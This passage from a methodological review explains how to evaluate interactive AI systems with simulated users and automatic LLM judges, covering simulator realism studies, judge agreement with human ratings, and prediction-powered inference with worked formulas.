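Evaluators should look at the index's components as well as the total. As a customer simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as the ECE between groups of people, but an index of only 60.3. The agent succeeded about as often with simulated customers as with real ones at each level of difficulty, even though the simulated customers wrote quite differently.

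More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 on the index and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2.

### Why agents had it easy

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed only a name and a postcode. Playing the same customer, GPT-4o gave both in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. It also tried a different approach more than twice as often as people, who were more likely to complain.

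Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. An evaluator who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect about 40% fewer failures than occurred with people. That rate was the highest of many results and may be partly due to chance, but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

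The human rate of 63.6% is also uncertain. It could be too low, because participants were playing a role, and someone who misreads an instruction about a parcel can cause a failure that a real customer would not. It could also be too high, because the researchers kept only conversations in which, according to an automatic check, the participant had followed the instructions and made a reasonable effort, whereas some real customers do neither.

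Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. On the 50 tasks where they tried this, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They tried only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work, but an evaluator would have to test it against people again.

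A harsher simulator isn't necessarily more realistic either. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which agents scored lower with a model fine-tuned to write realistic user messages, and presents this as evidence that ordinary simulators are too compliant. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned models than with people. The researchers think these models had trouble following the role-playing instructions. One of them sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

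### A more favourable result

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, in which the assistant either tutored the person in mathematics or helped them write a document. For each conversation, a language model wrote a profile of the user, covering what the student understood or the writer preferred, how long their messages were, and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o then played that user with the same assistant. The researchers compared a model's ratings of the simulated conversations with people's ratings of the real ones.

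Grouping the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or type of document gave 27 groups for each task. With profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without them. Profiles also cut the simulated students' messages from about 90 words to 24, closer to the human average of 16. A simulated conversation cost 9 or 10 cents, while a session with a person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for writing.

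Each profile came from the conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so it could carry information about the tutor into the test. For example, if a confusing tutor makes a student ask for help again and again, the profile will describe a student who often asks for help, and the simulated conversation may go badly for that reason. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and simulating that person's conversation with a different assistant.

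The correlations may also be weaker evidence about the assistants than they appear. Some of the agreement in tutoring could arise because problems that are hard for people are also hard for the simulator. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two weak ones, so a simulator could do fairly well just by rating those two lower.

### Which users does the simulator represent?

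In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues used 18 retail tasks from *τ-bench*, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three at each success rate from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers.

By design, the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer on these tasks was 50%. With US participants it was 45.2% overall, but the rate differed between groups. It was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, more than 10 points below it.

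An average can be correct only because errors cancel out. The calibration error for all US participants was 15.1 percentage points. For example, on the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Some of this gap is due to chance, because an agent that succeeds on a task one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. The agent could therefore probably have succeeded on some of the tasks at the 0% level. The groups of people in Zhou and colleagues' study also differed from each other by about 8 points on a similar measure, so the 15.1-point error is less serious than it looks.

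The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Human users were more often at fault, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who worked only from simulated failures might never learn that the agent needs to help customers explain what they want.

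An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who changed the simulator between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

### When people react to something the simulator ignores

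In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked which traits of an AI system affect an interaction when its goals partly conflict with the user's. In two scenarios, the AI system was a hiring manager negotiating salary and a start date. In three others, it had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product didn't suit the buyer. They varied five traits of the system, including its warmth and its transparency (whether the user could see some of its reasoning). They ran 2,000 conversations with simulated users and a parallel study with 290 people.

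In the simulated hiring negotiations, the user's personality mattered most and the system's traits had little effect. With human participants, the system's traits, especially transparency, mattered most in all five scenarios. An evaluator who had only the simulations might have concluded that letting applicants see the system's reasoning made little difference.

In the sales scenario, an automatic judge rated the conversations for truthfulness in both studies. Transparency lowered this rating with simulated users but raised it with people. However, the people found the transparent system less truthful, perhaps because they could see its reasoning about what to hide.

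The difference in the effect of personality may come partly from who took part. The researchers could tell a simulated user to be disagreeable, but only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, and one scenario had only two of those 25. The mix of participants doesn't explain the results for transparency, but each version of the system had only about 12 people per scenario, and the researchers didn't test individual effects for statistical significance. The study gives stronger evidence that simulations can mislead than it does about which traits matter.

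### Why the verdicts differ

Dou and colleagues tested whether a simulator ranks assistants in roughly the right order, while the two *τ-bench* studies tested whether it gives the right success rate for one agent. A simulator can rank agents correctly and still get their success rates wrong. For example, suppose one agent succeeds with 60% of people and 75% of simulated users, and another with 50% of people and 65% of simulated users. The simulator overstates both rates by 15 percentage points but still ranks the better agent first.

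The ranking of agents is wrong if they differ in a skill that the simulator makes unnecessary. For example, if one agent is better than another only because it asks for missing details, a simulated customer who volunteers every detail would make the two look equally good. Neither *τ-bench* study had people work with several agents, so neither shows how often this happens.

The simulators also had different information. Dou and colleagues' best simulators had profiles of real individuals, while the standard *τ-bench* simulators had only a task description. Zhou and colleagues' unsuccessful prompt described how people behave in general. Profiles of individuals may well work better, but the studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't establish this.

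Cohen and colleagues asked the harder question of what happens when the system changes. If a simulator inflates every score by the same amount, the error cancels out when the evaluator compares two versions of the system, but not if people react to the change and the simulator doesn't.

### Checks before relying on a simulator

An evaluator should first check whether the simulated user sticks to its role. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), researchers read 2,345 simulated messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey part of the task did so correctly. When a simulated user misstates the task, it causes failures that are not the tested system's fault.

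The evaluator should next compare simulated users with real ones on the behaviours that the system has to deal with, such as how much users reveal at once and how often they correct it. The comparison should cover both the average and the spread of each behaviour, with the difference between two groups of people as the standard. Asking people which conversations look real also helps. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

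Realistic messages don't guarantee a useful test, though. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared several measures of realism in simulated search sessions with how well the simulators ranked search systems. Across two datasets, the correlations were no stronger than about 0.43, although some reached 0.75 within one of them. The evaluator therefore has to check the ranking directly, with systems that people have also tried. A common measure is Kendall's $\tau$,

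$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a $\tau$ of 0.65 between a simulator's ranking of 14 search systems and the official one. That means about 75 of the 91 pairs were in the right order. The simulator was reliable where systems clearly differed in quality, so it could weed out weak candidates but might not pick the better of two good ones.

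People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants both rated and ranked four models, and the two orders agreed with a $\tau$ of only 0.57. A simulator that predicts individual preferences can't be expected to do much better than that.

Testing with a second simulator is worthwhile but doesn't replace testing with people. *EIBench* (2026) measures how well models handle emotional situations. Its two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but only at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on people's choices, so the simulators seem to miss some of the same things.

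To check success rates, the evaluator needs surprisingly few people if the error is large. Simulated conversations are cheap, so the evaluator can run enough of them to know the simulated rate precisely. If $p$ is the success rate with people and $d$ is the gap to detect, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

conversations, each with a different person. For a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, $n$ is about 90. For a gap of 5 percentage points, it is more than 700. The tasks should be the same on both sides and include easy and hard ones. If the evaluator used some people's conversations to improve the simulator, different people should take part in the check.

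| What the simulator gets right | What the evaluator can then claim | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| The order of several systems | Which similar systems are probably too weak to keep | Choosing between the leaders |
| Success rates for each level of difficulty and group of users | Roughly how often similar users would succeed on similar tasks | New kinds of user or task |
| The effects of changes to the system | Whether a similar change is likely to help | Features that earlier tests didn't include |
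| Users' behaviour, in average and spread | How the system behaves with partners who act this way | Whether partners find it human-like or want to work with it again |

For the picture-naming game, the evaluator could have people play with three of the ten versions, including one that looks good in simulation and one that looks bad. If results with a simulated Tom put the three in the same order as real people's results, and his accuracy improves from block to block about as theirs does, he can help screen the other seven. The evaluator still needs human-human pairs to judge whether any version's descriptions get shorter the way people's do. The evaluator should repeat the check when a new version communicates noticeably differently, because a simulated Tom might understand it when a real one would not.

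## Replacing human ratings with automatic ones, and correcting their errors

A simulated Tom can play hundreds of picture-naming games overnight, but the games still need scores. A program can count words and clicks. For anything that requires reading, evaluators often use an automatic judge, a language model that rates or labels an interaction in place of a person.

Automatic judges can be used to label a behaviour that someone has defined or to guess how a person felt. For example, an evaluator might ask whether the system's message contains a question about what Tom meant. The answer is in the transcript, and two careful readers should agree on it. The evaluator might also ask whether Tom felt that his partner was listening. Tom knows, but he may never have typed anything that shows it. Judges tend to do better at the first job than the second, so an evaluator should check them separately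 on each.

### Labelling a defined behaviour

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called AnthroBench. It looks for 14 behaviours that may lead users to see a chatbot as human, such as claiming to have a childhood or a body, or expressing empathy. A simulated user opened each of 960 conversations with a casual message, such as a question about what the chatbot had enjoyed doing as a child, and kept the conversation going for five turns. The researchers tested four systems from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

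A program counted first-person pronouns, and three language models from different developers labelled the other 13 behaviours. For each behaviour, a model received a definition, some examples of what did not count, and a single exchange between the user and the chatbot. The researchers left out examples of what did count because the models produced more false positives with them in pilot runs. Each model gave a short explanation and then answered yes or no. It did this three times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They counted a behaviour as present if at least two of the three models found it.

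To check the labels, 37 people read 924 exchanges, with three people reading each one. A judge and a person generally agreed about as often as two people did, but two people often disagreed about some behaviours. They gave the same answer about empathy only 56% of the time, and the judges' labels were also least precise for empathy. If people can't agree on what counts as empathy, the evaluator should improve the definition before looking for a better judge.

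High agreement can also be misleading. People agreed 96% of the time on whether the chatbot had referred to a friendship or romance with the user, mainly because it hardly ever did. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases where two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose a person finds a clarifying question in 5 of 100 messages and a judge finds none. They agree on 95 messages, but $P_e$ is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. On a similar measure, where 1 is perfect, people's agreement about friendship and romance was only 0.10.

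For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-turn test would have missed those appearances. This could happen even if the conversation did nothing to bring the behaviours out. If a behaviour occurred at random in 10% of messages, about 76% of its first appearances in a five-turn conversation would come after the first turn, because there are four later turns.

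Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours affect real users. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was instructed either to show the behaviours or to avoid them. The chatbot averaged 4.00 when instructed to show them and 3.25 when instructed to avoid them, on a five-point scale covering how human-like, natural, lifelike and conscious it seemed.

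The behaviours therefore affect judged human-likeness when a chatbot shows them all together. But these versions were extreme. The first was told to claim it had a body and to agree if the user suggested going for a run, while the second was not allowed to say "I". We can't tell from the experiment which behaviours mattered, or whether the smaller differences between ordinary chatbots would have any effect.

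A person describing figures to Tom would rarely mention their childhood, so AnthroBench's list is of limited use for studying partners. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, chose five behaviours that are closer to working together:

- perspective-taking, or considering what the partner knows or has
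- planning around what the partner is doing
- introspection, or reflecting on one's own decisions and mistakes
- theory of mind, or inferring beliefs or feelings that the partner has not expressed
- clarification, or asking for information when unsure

Two players had to recolour four boxes to match four others. One had an axe and the other a pickaxe, so neither could collect all the colours alone. The researchers ran 176 sessions between language models and 77 between a model and a person, with 27 people taking part.

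The judges read the transcripts in overlapping sections. For perspective-taking and introspection, they agreed most closely with a person when each section had 8 entries. The best length was 32 entries for clarification and 64 for theory of mind. A judge that sees one exchange at a time, as in AnthroBench, might miss these behaviours because it can't see what the partners already know.

The judges' agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from fair to substantial. One of the researchers assigned all the human labels. The researcher used the same labelled transcripts to choose the best judge for each behaviour and to measure its agreement, so agreement on new transcripts would probably be lower.

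The transcripts also included the models' private notes, which the partner never saw. The judges often found introspection, the most common behaviour, in these notes. An evaluator who wants to know what a partner experienced should remove them before the judge reads the transcript.

More collaborative behaviour did not mean more success at the task. MiniMax-M2 showed four of the five behaviours less often than the other two models, yet pairs of MiniMax-M2 copies finished the task 96% of the time. Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around its partner most often, but its pairs finished only half the time. Counting questions doesn't distinguish a considerate partner from a confused one, because both may ask often.

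### Guessing how a partner felt

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the people who played *τ-bench*'s customers also answered a questionnaire about the agent. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. On average, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did, which is more than half the width of the scale. It also overestimated their willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points. But it rated task completion slightly lower than they did, so subtracting the same amount from every answer wouldn't correct its ratings.

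Users also often disagreed with *τ-bench*'s own check of the final database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes. Of those that passed, they judged 67% to be full successes and 33% to be failures or only partial successes, so they were about as likely to call a conversation successful whether it had passed or failed. This disagreement doesn't show in the overall rates, because these figures imply that users considered about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the 63.6% that passed.

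The users were not always right, since a customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. The rules can also be wrong, for example when a task has more than one acceptable solution. The rule-based score better measures whether the agent did what the task's author specified, while the questionnaire better measures whether the customer was satisfied.

In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer collaborations. They recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals from 40 occupations using Claude and other AI tools for their own work. One architect asked Claude for a floor plan, then rebuilt part of it in design software. The professionals divided their work into steps and rated the collaboration and the quality of the output from 1 to 5. Models predicted these ratings from a video of each step.

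The rank correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.14 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on only 276 of the 508 steps because of the cost. No model had a smaller average error than someone who always guessed the most common rating. About 85% of the ratings in the sessions were 4 or 5, so a judge could come close most of the time without telling good collaborations from bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted an average of 4.83 for steps that the professionals rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they rated 5.

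Giving models more context didn't reliably improve their predictions. Hayati and colleagues tried adding chat logs and a detailed outline of who did what, but no combination raised the correlation for satisfaction above 0.38. The outlines improved some models' predictions of output quality. In a separate test, models predicted whether a professional would adopt, modify or reject something the AI had produced. Chat logs from the three previous steps improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions, but the improvement disappeared when it was given the whole session's chat log.

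On the same recordings, labelling a professional's response was easier than predicting it. When the video included the response, GPT-6 Astra labelled it as adopting, modifying or rejecting the AI's work with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. When the video stopped before the response, the model scored about 0.51. Always answering "adopt" would score 0.27.

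Language models can guess some feelings better than others. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot. The models took the robot's role and rated how each person had felt. Their ratings of enjoyment correlated with people's own at 0.46 to 0.72. But their ratings of comfort correlated negatively, at −0.44 to −0.67, so the people they rated as most comfortable tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest.

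One explanation is that enjoyment shows in what people say, while someone can talk eagerly to a robot and still find it strange. The exact correlations are uncertain because the study had only 25 people, but all five models made the same mistake. The models also gave very similar answers when the researchers repeated the questions, so asking a judge several times does not prevent this kind of error.

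No judge is likely to match the partners' ratings perfectly, because two people with the same experience may give it a 4 and a 5. To estimate how closely a judge could match them, the evaluator can ask other people to guess the ratings from the same transcripts. If these people do no better than the judge, the transcripts probably lack the information needed to guess more accurately.

### Predicting preferences from how a program plays

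In a game, an evaluator can also look for properties of the program that predict whether people will like it. In their 2025 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues first had the programs play with each other, 125 games per pairing, and measured how the programs played. Then 241 people played four games with each of two programs and rated them on teamwork, trust and predictability.

The table shows how closely each measure correlated with people's ratings. Siu and colleagues calculated the correlations with and without a program that played at random, because its results were so unusual.

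| Measure | Without the random player | With the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the program's moves | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Score with programs trained in the same way | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Score with unrelated programs | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Diversity is the entropy of a program's moves, which is high if the program makes many kinds of move about equally often. Among the seven programs that tried to play well, diversity predicted people's ratings better than the team's score did. A program's score with programs trained in the same way was also a slightly better predictor than the team's score, but its score with unrelated programs was almost useless for predicting ratings.

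The random player had the most diverse moves and the worst ratings, so including it removed the correlation between diversity and ratings. Developers who rewarded diversity alone could end up with a program like that. Even without the random player, diversity accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings. The study had hundreds of ratings but only seven programs, and the measures might have ranked differently with another seven.

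Checking for obvious blunders may be more practical. People could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that came after the program played a card, 43% were for cards it had enough information to identify as unplayable. Programs that more often discarded cards they had enough information to identify as playable also received lower ratings. An evaluator can count both mistakes in games between programs, then fix or drop the programs that make them most often before recruiting anyone.

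### Subtracting the judge's error

A judge with known faults can still reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs. The judge rates every session, and people rate a random subset. The evaluator measures the judge's average error in that subset and subtracts it from the judge's ratings of the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added a way to adjust how much weight the judge's ratings get.

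Suppose 1,000 people have worked with a system and 100 of them, chosen at random, have rated it. Their average rating is 3.9, while the judge gives the same 100 sessions an average of 4.5. The judge's average for the other 900 sessions is 4.6. Since the judge was 0.6 points too high on the sessions that people rated, subtracting 0.6 from 4.6 gives a corrected estimate of 4.0.

In general, with $n$ rated sessions and $N$ unrated ones, the estimate is

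$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_n + \lambda\left(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\right).$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is people's average rating, $\bar f_n$ is the judge's average for the same sessions, and $\bar f_N$ is the judge's average for the sessions people didn't rate. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's ratings count. The formula gives $3.9 + (4.6 - 4.5) = 4.0$ when $\lambda = 1$, as in the example, and just $\bar Y_n$ when $\lambda = 0$.

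A judge can be far too generous without biasing this estimate. If GPT-5.1 overrated human-likeness by exactly 1.11 points in every session, both of its averages would be 1.11 too high and the error would cancel. What matters is whether the judge's ratings go up and down with people's. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of people's ratings, and $\sigma_f$ that of the judge's. The variance of the estimate is

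$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda r\sigma\sigma_f}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \dfrac{r\sigma}{\sigma_f}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N+n}$, which gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right].$$

The term before the brackets is the variance from human ratings alone. The factor in brackets is the share of that variance that remains when the judge's ratings are also used. Dividing $n$ by that share gives the number of human ratings needed for the same precision without a judge.

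| Correlation between judge and people | Value of 100 ratings plus 900 unrated sessions | Value of 100 ratings plus unlimited unrated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 101 ratings | 101 ratings |
| 0.38 | 115 ratings | 117 ratings |
| 0.60 | 148 ratings | 156 ratings |
| 0.80 | 236 ratings | 278 ratings |
| 0.90 | 369 ratings | 526 ratings |

The correlations of 0.08 and 0.38 come from Hayati and colleagues' study, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra respectively. They are rank correlations, so the results are approximate. A judge as good as GPT-6 Astra would be worth 15 extra ratings, and collecting more unrated sessions would hardly help. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would more than double the value of the human ratings.

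The choice of weight matters when the judge is weak. If $r$ is 0.38 and the judge's ratings vary as much as people's, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.34. With $\lambda = 1$, combining the 100 human ratings with the judge's would give an estimate only as precise as 74 human ratings alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the best weight from the data, which makes the result essentially never worse than using human ratings alone. That guarantee is for large samples, and with only a few dozen human ratings the estimated weight could be far from the best one.

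The weight can also be negative. A judge whose ratings had a correlation of −0.67 with people's comfort would be as useful as one with a correlation of 0.67, because the formula squares $r$. Either judge would make the 100 human ratings as informative as about 168. Without the human ratings, though, nobody would know that the first judge's ratings tend to fall as people's comfort rises.

The correction applies to averages and doesn't fix individual ratings. An evaluator who wants to find the sessions where people were unhappy still has to ask those people or read the transcripts.

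### Which sessions can be included

The correction works because the rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, so the judge's two averages differ only by chance. Simulated conversations come from a different population. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 900 unrated sessions with simulated ones, in which the customers are more cooperative and the judge's average rises to 4.9. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate becomes $3.9 + (4.9 - 4.5) = 4.3$ instead of 4.0, and the extra 0.3 points come from the simulator. Adding more simulated conversations would make the estimate look more precise but would not remove this error.

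Simulations can still help if the evaluator uses them to predict results on each task. For example, the evaluator could run every *τ-bench* task with a simulated customer, then have people do a random subset of the tasks. The simulated result serves as the judge's rating, and the result with a person serves as the human rating. Both groups of tasks then come from the same population, even though simulated and real customers behave differently. The benefit depends on how well success with a simulated customer predicts success with a person on the same task.

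Volunteered ratings cause a subtler problem. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, applied the correction to over 36,000 sessions in which people used a coding agent for their own work. Users could give the agent one to five stars after each piece of work, but only about 5% of sessions received a rating. The researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had pushed code to the project's repository. It predicted ratings better than language models that read the whole session.

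The correction narrowed the confidence intervals for comparisons between versions of the agent by nearly 40% on average, about as much as having almost three times as many ratings would. By the formula above, this would require a correlation of about 0.8. The results also differed from those of coding benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task.

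Users chose whether to rate, so the rated sessions were not a random sample. Chen and colleagues compared them with the unrated sessions and found that users had sent more messages in the rated ones, while the other differences were small. This is reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in ways that the 15 features don't capture. If people who gave up in annoyance seldom left a rating, the estimate would be too high however many sessions the model rated. It would be safer to choose some users at random and try hard to get a rating from each.

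*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model making the predictions should be independent of the data used for the correction. If an evaluator adjusts a judge's instructions until the judge agrees with 100 human ratings, its error on those 100 will be smaller than its error on other data. The evaluator should therefore use one set of ratings to improve the judge and another to correct for its errors.

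Each system also needs its own correction. Suppose a judge overrates one system by 0.6 points and another by 0.2, perhaps because it gives higher scores to the first one's style of writing. If people like both equally, the judge will score the first system 0.4 points higher. Correcting both scores by the second system's error would leave that gap unchanged. Chen and colleagues avoided this by estimating the average and the weight separately for each version of their agent.

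### Where the correction saves money

In a study with recruited partners, most of the cost is in the sessions. After a half-hour game, asking someone whether they played with a human takes only a few seconds. Detecting a difference between 84% and 74% of partners saying "person" took about 260 answers per condition. An automatic judge whose correlation with those answers is 0.38 would reduce that to about 226, given nine unrated games for every rated one. But the evaluator would also have to run more than 2,000 additional games without asking the partner, so it would be much cheaper to ask everyone.

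The correction is more useful when sessions already exist and ratings are scarce, as with Chen and colleagues' coding agent. It also helps when a third person has to read something to rate it. For example, if 100 pairs play 50 rounds of the picture-naming game, they produce at least 5,000 messages. To estimate how often the system asks for clarification, people could label 500 randomly chosen messages and an automatic judge could label them all. If the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.8 with the human labels, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,180 human labels alone.

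That figure treats the messages as independent, so the evaluator should spread the human labels across all the pairs and calculate the margin of error with the pair as the unit. A similar problem arises in search, where people judge single documents but the quality score covers a whole page of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to this case, with language models as judges, and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

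People can label some kinds of messages at a higher rate than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model rates everything and people rate more of the cases where its ratings predict theirs poorly. For example, people might label 20% of the messages about empathy and 5% of those about clarifying questions. Because the evaluator set these rates, they can correct for them in the analysis and avoid giving empathy too much weight. The paper also shows how to choose the numbers of human and automatic ratings needed to detect a difference of a given size.

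*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that ranking models reliably requires continued human ratings unless the automatic judge is perfect, which real judges aren't. It also gives a procedure for learning during the study how far the evaluator can reduce the number of these ratings without losing precision. If an evaluator tests ten versions of a system over two years, a judge that worked well on the first version can reduce the number of human ratings needed for the tenth, but some of the people who talk with the tenth version still have to rate it.
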